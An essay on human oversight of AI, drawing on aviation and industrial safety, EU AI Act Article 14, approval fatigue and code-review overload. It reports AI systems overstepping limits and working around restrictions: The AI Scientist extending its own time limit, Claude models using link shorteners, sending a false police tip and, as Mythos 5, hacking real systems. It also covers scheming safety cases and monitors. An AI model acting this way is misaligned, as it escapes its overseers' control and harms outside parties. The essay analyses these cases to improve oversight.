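Airline flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much any one of these institutions contributed. Aircraft, simulators, weather forecasts and warning systems improved over the same period, and the institutions also affected one another. NASA credits its reporting system with helping to bring about TCAS and the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical stages of flight. If TCAS then prevents a collision, the reports deserve some of the credit, but nobody can calculate how much, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

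Fatal accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a check works. Suppose a country expects four in a decade but has two after introducing a new check. If the check did nothing, the country would still have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The evidence is better for harms that happen often. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random, which let David Levine and colleagues compare them with similar firms it had not chosen. In 2012 they reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, with no detectable loss of jobs. This is strong evidence that an inspector's visit can make an ordinary workplace safer. It is much weaker evidence that inspections prevent explosions and meltdowns, because a plant can have very few cuts and falls while a shutdown valve is stuck.

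## How have AI rules and products used these ideas?

Much of the checking in aviation and industry happens once a system is in use. The European Union's AI Act tries to secure human supervision earlier, by making it a condition of selling AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or marks examinations. Article 14, which sets out this requirement, is titled "Human oversight", but most of what it requires is control in the sense used for the reactor, because the person can still change the outcome.

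### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose an employer uses AI software to score job applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter supervises it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that puts the software on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the employer to take. Either way, the recruiter must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

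- (a) Understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. She might need to know that the provider tested it only on office jobs, and to notice if it began rejecting everyone from one city.
- (b) Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of doing well in the job, or a better application than 70% of the others.
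- (d) Decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or interrupt the software with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this list matches supervisory control as Sheridan described it. Clauses (a) and (c) cover monitoring and diagnosing, and clauses (d) and (e) cover intervening. The stop button comes from machine safety, where ISO forbids designers from using one as a substitute for other safeguards.

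Clause (b) reflects the experiments on automation bias, but it requires only awareness of this bias. A provider could try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but urging people to pay attention did not help in the vigilance experiments.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, all obvious uses for such systems, where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Separate verification is sensible, but both people start from the same suggested match, so they may make the same mistakes.

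### What the employer must do, and when

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its deployer. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

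The Act therefore puts duties on the organisation as well as the person at the screen, as Britain's workplace safety law does. But it doesn't require the recruiter to hold a licence or pass a test. A separate duty to support AI literacy among staff is even looser. When the European Union reworded that duty in July 2026, it specified that companies don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

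The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. For uses the Act lists, such as hiring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then don't have to meet the rules until their design changes significantly. If a provider first sells the hiring software in November 2027, for example, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting them.

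The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### No clock, no workload limit, no test

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to respond, how many decisions one person may supervise, or how a provider should show that people catch errors. Other fields have tried to answer these questions. Chemical plants compare the operator's response time with the process safety time, Medicare stops paying for medical direction above four patients, and some plants time their operators' responses to alarms.

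If the recruiter has to review 1,000 scores in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. Her employer cannot tell from Article 14 whether that is enough, and Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases, or learning where the AI was weak and checking there. The workshops were small and aimed to design better screens, so they don't show how many answers a person can check reliably. But they do suggest that employers should tell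 reviewers what to look for.

The Act's defenders can reply that no single number would suit hiring, border control and medical devices, and that the word "effectively" already sets a minimum. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that some vagueness is useful, but object that the clauses mix very concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with very loose ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. They also point out that clause (c) covers the system's output but no clause mentions its input. For example, a recruiter may understand what a score means but not know that the software didn't process the second page of the application.

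Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. But meeting a standard creates only a presumption that a system complies, so courts may still have to decide what effective oversight is. The need for flexibility doesn't explain why the Act has no explicit requirement to test human oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets nuclear plants choose how much time to allow for operators to respond, but requires them to justify the choice.

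### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, offer courts and standards bodies a definition under which a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Failures from other fields illustrate the first three, and the last example is theirs.

| Condition | What the person needs | Example of its absence |
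|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the outcome | The Qantas captain pulled back on the stick and at first nothing happened |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the danger and the remedy | The Three Mile Island crew thought the reactor had too much water |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and carry out her decisions | The F-16 student pilot lost consciousness |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing the risk | A manager must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the "best" candidates |

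Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a person without power or knowledge is both a poor safeguard and a poor person to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which a drone crashed under human oversight, found that people in that position tend to agree. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment shows only how overseers judge themselves, and a court or a newspaper may judge them differently.

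Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well. It has little on the fourth, because the law regulates what people do more than why they do it. Employers can damage a supervisor's intentions without meaning to. If the recruiter has to file a report every time she overrides a score, she may stop overriding scores when she can't easily explain why.

The definition is more useful for finding what is wrong with a safeguard than for deciding whether it is good enough. A control-room operator could meet all four conditions and still miss one alarm in ten. Whether her knowledge and attention are "sufficient" depends on what failure rate is acceptable, which the conditions don't specify.

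### Who watches more than one decision?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, put more weight on results. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People must monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

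"Deliberate" excludes a common arrangement in which everyone assumes that somebody would notice a problem. An organisation has to name the people who oversee the system, train them and give them time. Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers, which hospital software can illustrate:

- In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient.
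- In systemic oversight, a developer follows the AI's performance over many patients and retrains it if its accuracy slips.
- In compliance oversight, a compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual obligations, and can require retraining.

The second layer matters because people can correct an AI's individual errors without realising that it is failing in general, as happened in the heart-sound experiment.

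Gaube and colleagues also rank three standards for effectiveness from least to most demanding. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The second is error detection, in which the person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is synergy, in which the person corrects the AI when it is wrong, leaves it alone when it is right, and so does better with it than either would alone. The doctors who consulted GPT-4 fell well short of the third standard, because the model did better alone than they did with it.

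The order is reasonable for a doctor at a desk, who can take over a case by reading the file, but it is doubtful for fast systems. The Air France pilots only had to meet the "easiest" standard, and they had less than five minutes to meet it.

### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

All these proposals assume that a well-designed human check is worth having. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that governments should start from that assumption. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. In a typical case, a judge sees a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend and then decides whether to release him before trial.

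Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. The second flaw follows from the first. If an agency can use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person signs off on each decision, the signature makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it. The agency and the supplier can then blame the person who signed.

Green proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that any human check works. The public would review the document, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. The document resembles the safety case for an offshore platform, and it could fail in the same way if officials wrote it to justify a decision they had already made.

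The first flaw may be less general than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed and cite studies in which people did catch automated errors. Training that exposes people to a system's mistakes can also help. But Green's argument doesn't require oversight to always fail, because an agency that relies on a human check without testing it can't know whether that check works, and Article 14 doesn't clearly require anyone to find out.

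### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

People also disagree about the human's role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, such as the use of force. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections that engineers use to train the model.

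AI agents combine all three. An agent is a system, usually based on a language model, that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and it requests permission to delete a folder. If she clicks "approve", she is supposed to have checked that nobody needs the folder. Her click also authorises the deletion, and the company may use it to train the next model.

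These purposes have competing requirements. To prevent harm, the programmer needs time to look inside the folder. To authorise the deletion, she needs only the right to decide. To train a model, engineers want many decisions that each reflect real judgement. If she approves without looking, she fails to prevent harm, and her click may also teach the model that careless deletions are acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this feedback loop is possible.

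Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a clearer distinction based on cause and effect. They call a person in the loop a gate, since nothing happens without her, and a person on the loop a switch. Many people read the EU's data protection law as requiring a gate, since it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A clerk who approves everything is still a gate, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a person who is prepared and able to correct the system.

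Users of agents also mean different things by "human control." *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities in their first days and found that human control was a common theme in both. It mostly meant permissions and limits on what an agent could do in the community for people running their own agents, but had more to do with trust and who was responsible for an agent's posts in the one about a social network for agents.

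### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. But Mitchell and colleagues say users often approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. People in the industry call this approval fatigue. Each prompt also interrupts the user's own work.

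Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. A user who hardly ever finds a reason to refuse has little reason to read the next prompt closely. But the figure doesn't prove fatigue, since careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, users seem to move from gate to switch as they gain experience. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions they stopped or missed.

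Watching an agent is difficult because there is so much to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system in which five agents work together. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed, a user would need about half an hour to check how they reached an answer of a few words.

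According to studies cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers often take shortcuts when supervising AI agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. Much of their evidence concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so the claim is plausible for agents but still thinly supported.

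They recommend adding friction at a few well-chosen points and rotating the people who supervise. The first recommendation resembles alarm rationalisation. A prompt for every harmless file the agent opens uses up attention the programmer will need when the agent asks to delete a folder.

### The agent and the flies

Passi and Singh also studied supervision in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary laboratory tasks using methods that scientists would accept. They set the tasks, ran the agents, then examined the results and the records of the agents' actions.

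In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's final figures fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of its output. For example, using invented numbers, if the group sped up by 5 mm per second on average and this fly by 5.1, nobody would notice the error, but another fly might have sped up by 9.

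The agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The programming language Python counts items from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. This second problem is harder to see because the program runs without errors and the graph looks normal.

The lead researcher relied on a few graphs that a biologist can check at a glance. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, for example, so their lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Like the material balance that could have exposed the false valve reading at Milford Haven, this is a check on the process itself. It would not reveal a one-frame shift, though, because the lines would still alternate.

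The fieldwork shows that checking results can miss a bad method, but not how often this happens. It covered one team that was looking for faults and had the expertise to find them. The team also reviewed most of the agents' work afterwards, so the study is weaker evidence of whether anyone could have caught these errors while an agent was running.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

Because live monitoring is so demanding, Passi and Singh also look at what users can do beforehand, which they call steering. A user can limit which folders an agent may open, cap its spending, or explain how to do the task. Sheridan would call this planning and programming. Baum and Laux count steering as supervision if the person later checks how the limits worked and revises them. They think it may remain practical when agents act too fast for anyone to follow.

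The biology team argued about how much of the method to give the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a brief prompt but cost more to run with a detailed one. A scientist who has to spell out every step also gains little by delegating the work.

A limit works only if the agent can't change it. Otherwise it is only an instruction, unlike an interlock, which works whether or not the machine follows instructions. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research by itself. Users could set a time limit for each experiment, but when some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

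Passi and Singh conclude that users can't supervise agents alone. They want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They also want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords and demand its records after a failure.

### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, a requirement the AI Scientist would have broken.

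Microsoft was not yet using the draft code in training, and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, the code will describe how a model should behave, but users will still need evidence that the model behaves that way and a way to stop it that works even if it doesn't follow instructions.

Two other companies have let outsiders in to look for such evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station in banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

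OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, these evaluators see things that a company might leave out of its own reports. But the inspectors work for a regulator that can enforce its rules, while the evaluators are there by agreement with the company they assess.

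The limits on publication already matter. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, so it could disagree with the company in public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

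## Which lessons transfer to AI systems, and which do not?

The reports outside evaluators can give on what an AI system did don't make the system any easier to supervise. A reactor operator can do her job because engineers and regulators spent decades creating the conditions for it. The plant runs within known limits, she has trained for its likely faults, the instruments show what it is doing, and she has minutes to respond. If she fails, a separate system can safely shut down the reactor. The company can also learn from records of earlier accidents.

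AI systems differ in how many of these conditions they meet. Three examples are software that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye, a coding agent that changes a company's software, and a general-purpose agent with a web browser, an email account and permission to spend money.

| Condition | Eye-screening classifier | Coding agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating envelope | Yes, if the clinic tests only the approved patients | Partly: a small change can affect distant parts of the software | No: users keep giving it new kinds of task |
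| Known failure modes | Mostly: missed disease and false alarms | Partly: tests catch the bugs someone thought of | Only a few |
| Visible state | Partly: staff see the result but not the reasons | Partly: the changes are on record but may be too many to read | Partly: its effects on other people's systems may be invisible |
| Enough time | Yes | Yes, if changes wait for approval | Only for actions that wait for approval |
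| Trained operator | Partly: clinic staff can run the test but not read the images | Usually | Often not |
| Independent safeguards | Partly: specialists check the patients it refers but not those it clears | Yes, if the company sets up tests, access limits and backups | Partly: limits on access and spending |
| Safe state | Yes: send the patient to a specialist | Usually: keep running the old version | Sometimes: stopping can leave a task half done |
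| Incident data | Good from trials, weaker from routine use | Plentiful, but less relevant after each new model | Growing, but from very varied tasks |

The classifier resembles a machine with a guard, because it does one thing and researchers can measure how often it fails. The general-purpose agent does not fully meet any of the conditions. The coding agent is somewhere in between, depending largely on how the company uses it.

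### More work than anyone can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company until April 2026, when it roughly reached the target.

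By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People also commented on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without any comment. Reviewers may have read those carefully, but the record isn't enough to tell.

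Reviewers had too much to read, but they were no more lenient with changes written with AI. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to more bug fixes over the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures do not cover outages or code that has become hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed, with no cap on spending for AI tools.

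*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations working on AI, found a similar but less consistent pattern in public code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%.

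Medicare limits how many patients an anaesthesiologist may direct at once, and a software company could limit its reviewers' workloads the same way. The company would then have to produce less or let some changes through unread. A recommendation by He and colleagues is to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer check.

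Reviewers can also use AI to read faster. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This is a sensible response to overload, but it makes the human check less independent. If the AI overlooks a dangerous line, the reviewer may never look at it, much as a reactor operator gets no warning when the alarm shares a stuck thermometer with the reactor's controls.

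### Tasks without fixed limits

An infusion pump has a permitted range of doses, an autopilot has limits on height, speed and weather, and an industrial robot may work inside a cage. Manheim and Homewood use these examples to show how people can supervise machines that operate within strict limits. They add that human error and alert fatigue can still cause failures.

A general-purpose agent's limits depend on what its users ask for, and a change of use can remove a safeguard without any change to the machine. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. If parents start using it to send their children to school, nobody in the car can take over.

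Developers have trouble describing these limits even in documents meant to establish safety. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review of the case by six outsiders, who used methods from older safety-critical industries. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android.

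The reviewers praised the document's clear argument and open evaluations, but they had only what DeepMind had published, and it was unclear whether the company had used the document to decide on a release. An engineer can't say how a safeguard might fail without knowing what it is attached to.

The case assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing an accident in which nobody hid anything. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A supervisor could not have checked nearly 1,500 orders a second one by one, though she might have stopped the system if she had known what was wrong.

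### One fault in many copies

Copies of an AI model tend to have the same weaknesses, whereas two radiologists may make different mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

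The other 34 runs show that copies don't always behave alike. But a company that saw one harmful run couldn't treat it as one bad employee's lapse, because every copy it used might do the same thing in a similar situation. Aviation has long dealt with this problem. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software, so regulators grounded the whole fleet after the second crash. One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can reach every copy, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one at a time.

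Using a second company's model as a checker should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible causes.

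That figure is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks. Three sensible people forecasting a coin toss would all say 50%, and their errors would be identical on every toss. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related point about question difficulty. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1%. But if all the errors fall in the harder half, where each model is wrong 20% of the time, both will be wrong on 2% of the whole set, even if their errors within that half are unrelated.

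Researchers studying the models need to know why they fail together, but someone relying on the second model as a safeguard mainly needs to know how often. That person should measure the joint failure rate directly instead of multiplying the models' separate failure rates.

### A supervisor who knows less than the system

A check pilot knows how to fly the aircraft, and an attending physician can usually do what she asks of a resident, but a person supervising an AI may not be able to do its task as well as the AI can. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026.

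Suppose an expert checks such a model by answering each question herself and using her own answer whenever the two differ. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right and the model wrong on about 4% of the questions (0.65 × 0.06), while the model will be right and she wrong on about 33% (0.94 × 0.35). She would replace roughly eight correct answers with wrong ones for every mistake she fixed.

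The article also warns, as Bainbridge did, that supervisors lose skill when a machine does the work that kept them in practice. It recommends regular practice without the AI and proof that a reviewer can override it in practice. It also proposes asking whether a supervisor could still do the job unaided. That question suits a doctor who must take over when the software fails, but it is too strict for someone who only has to accept or reject a result. A biologist who couldn't write the program for analysing a fly's walk can still see that the fly's left and right legs should alternate. Manheim and Homewood likewise point out that developers can test AI-written code automatically, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties, even when they can't follow each change as the AI makes it. A supervisor who knows less than the system needs this kind of separate evidence, because her own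 opinion of the answer adds little.

### Systems that work around restrictions

Engineers in the older fields worry about people defeating safeguards, as bakery workers sometimes do when they prop open a mixer's safety lid. They seldom worry about the machine doing so, because a machine like a mixer doesn't disable its own safeguards. An AI agent might, so engineers working with AI agents have to consider both possibilities.

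Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it.

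Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Claude was supposed to generate and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a police department's form for tips about an unsolved homicide, it wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

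A better instruction might have prevented the false tip, because nobody had thought to forbid it. It would have helped less with the link shorteners, where Claude got around an existing limit. Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That restriction works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

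Anthropic had already built something closer to an interlock. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the software flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a lid switch, it has to interpret what an action means, so it can make mistakes that a switch cannot.

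People also need to see what an agent is doing, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Ten harmful actions a week

Layer of protection analysis, a method from chemical engineering, can show how these problems combine. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agent proposes 10 harmful actions a week, such as deleting records it should keep, and a person reviews every action before it runs.

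A fresh reviewer who misses 1 in 10 lets 1 harmful action through each week. A tired one who misses half lets 5 through. Now the company adds a permission limit, a separate control that blocks deletions, and finds that it fails 1 time in 100. With the tired reviewer, the result is:

10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 harmful actions a week

That is about one every 20 weeks. Even with a poor reviewer, the company does much better than it did with a good reviewer and no limit.

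But the multiplication is valid only if the limit's failures are independent of the reviewer's. Perhaps the limit fails when a deletion looks like routine tidying, which is also when people are most easily fooled. At worst, the reviewer misses every action that gets past the limit, and the company has 0.1 harmful actions a week instead of 0.05. With the fresh reviewer, the increase is larger, from 0.01 to 0.1.

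A careless design can make the limit almost worthless, for example by letting the reviewer lift it with one click. A tired reviewer who approves a deletion without reading it will probably approve lifting the limit too, and nearly all 5 harmful actions will go through.

The agent might also keep trying. If it finds 50 different ways to attempt each deletion, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the limit, the chance that at least one works is:

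1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

About 2 of the 5 actions that the tired reviewer approved would then succeed each week. The company's figure of 1 in 100 was correct for a single attempt, but it does not apply to an agent that looks for ways around a refusal. This is a good reason to end the task at the first blocked action, as Anthropic's software does.

### Pause, replay and reverse

Supervising AI is easier in some ways than supervising an aircraft. Many AI tasks can wait for an hour or a month, but a crew can't stop in mid-air to think. UK AISI, for example, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident with Mythos 5. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AISI could resume most of the paused tests by the start of October.

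AI agents can also leave very complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. A first scan selected 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

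No airline could search its past operations so thoroughly. But a search helps only if it covers the right records. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. And because Claude carried out the closer review of the 9.2 million, it may have shared some weaknesses with the models it was checking.

Researchers can replay an AI incident with one thing changed. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. This is evidence against the explanation that it attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. Accident investigators can put a crew in a simulator, but they can't return the same pilots to the same moment with no memory of what happened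 next.

Repeated testing can also measure an AI agent's reliability more precisely than the older fields usually measure people's. The chemical plants described earlier timed 78 responses to alarms, while a developer can run an agent 3,000 times on a task. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete all 3,000 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. This evidence applies only to the version tested and to similar tasks, and users may ask for something different.

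Some mistakes are reversible too. Manheim and Homewood mention that banks sometimes catch a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it, and a company can restore an old version of its software. But it can't unsend a false tip to the police, and Knight Capital couldn't simply take back millions of orders. So before an organisation gives an agent a task, it should know which of the agent's actions it could undo and how quickly it would notice a mistake.

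### Is meaningful supervision sometimes impossible?

Manheim and Homewood argue that some AI systems act faster than a person can respond, and that others are too poorly understood for anyone to recognise a failure in time. They say that a developer, or an organisation using the system, must therefore justify its supervision for each risk by explaining how it works, what it depends on and how it could fail, and that it is not enough to say there is a human in the loop.

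The more optimistic view is that people fail because organisations give them badly designed jobs. The World Economic Forum article calls for practice and a proven ability to override, and He and colleagues ask companies to plan for review as carefully as they plan for production. Much of the evidence from aviation and industry supports this view, including the evidence for fewer alarms and symptom-based procedures.

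A simple measure that Manheim and Homewood suggest helps to show where the two views really differ:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of the system's work that anyone checks, detection is the share of faults in that work that the checkers find, and remediation is the share of found faults that they fix before serious harm. If reviewers at the software company, with its 68% coverage, find half the faults in the work they check and fix 90% of those in time, they stop 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 31% of all faults. Training that raised detection to 80% would bring this to 49%. Training could not raise it above 68%, because nobody checks the other 32% of the work.

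If the harm is instant and permanent, even a skilled reviewer can't remedy it, so Manheim and Homewood are right that supervising the system as it runs achieves nothing. But the company could change the system. It could hold an agent's emails for an hour before sending them, or make deleted files recoverable for a month. Supervision is often impossible only at the speed and freedom the company would like, and a company that refuses to limit either shouldn't claim that a person is in control.

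Redesign works less well for dangers nobody has thought of, since a company can't measure how well its reviewers detect faults it doesn't know to look for. Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but warn against relying on control or oversight for systems with unknown risks. They also accept that some uses, such as a text adventure game, need little or no supervision. They have the better argument on the main question, because good design can make supervision effective, but only evidence about the particular system can show that it has.

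### Sorting the lessons

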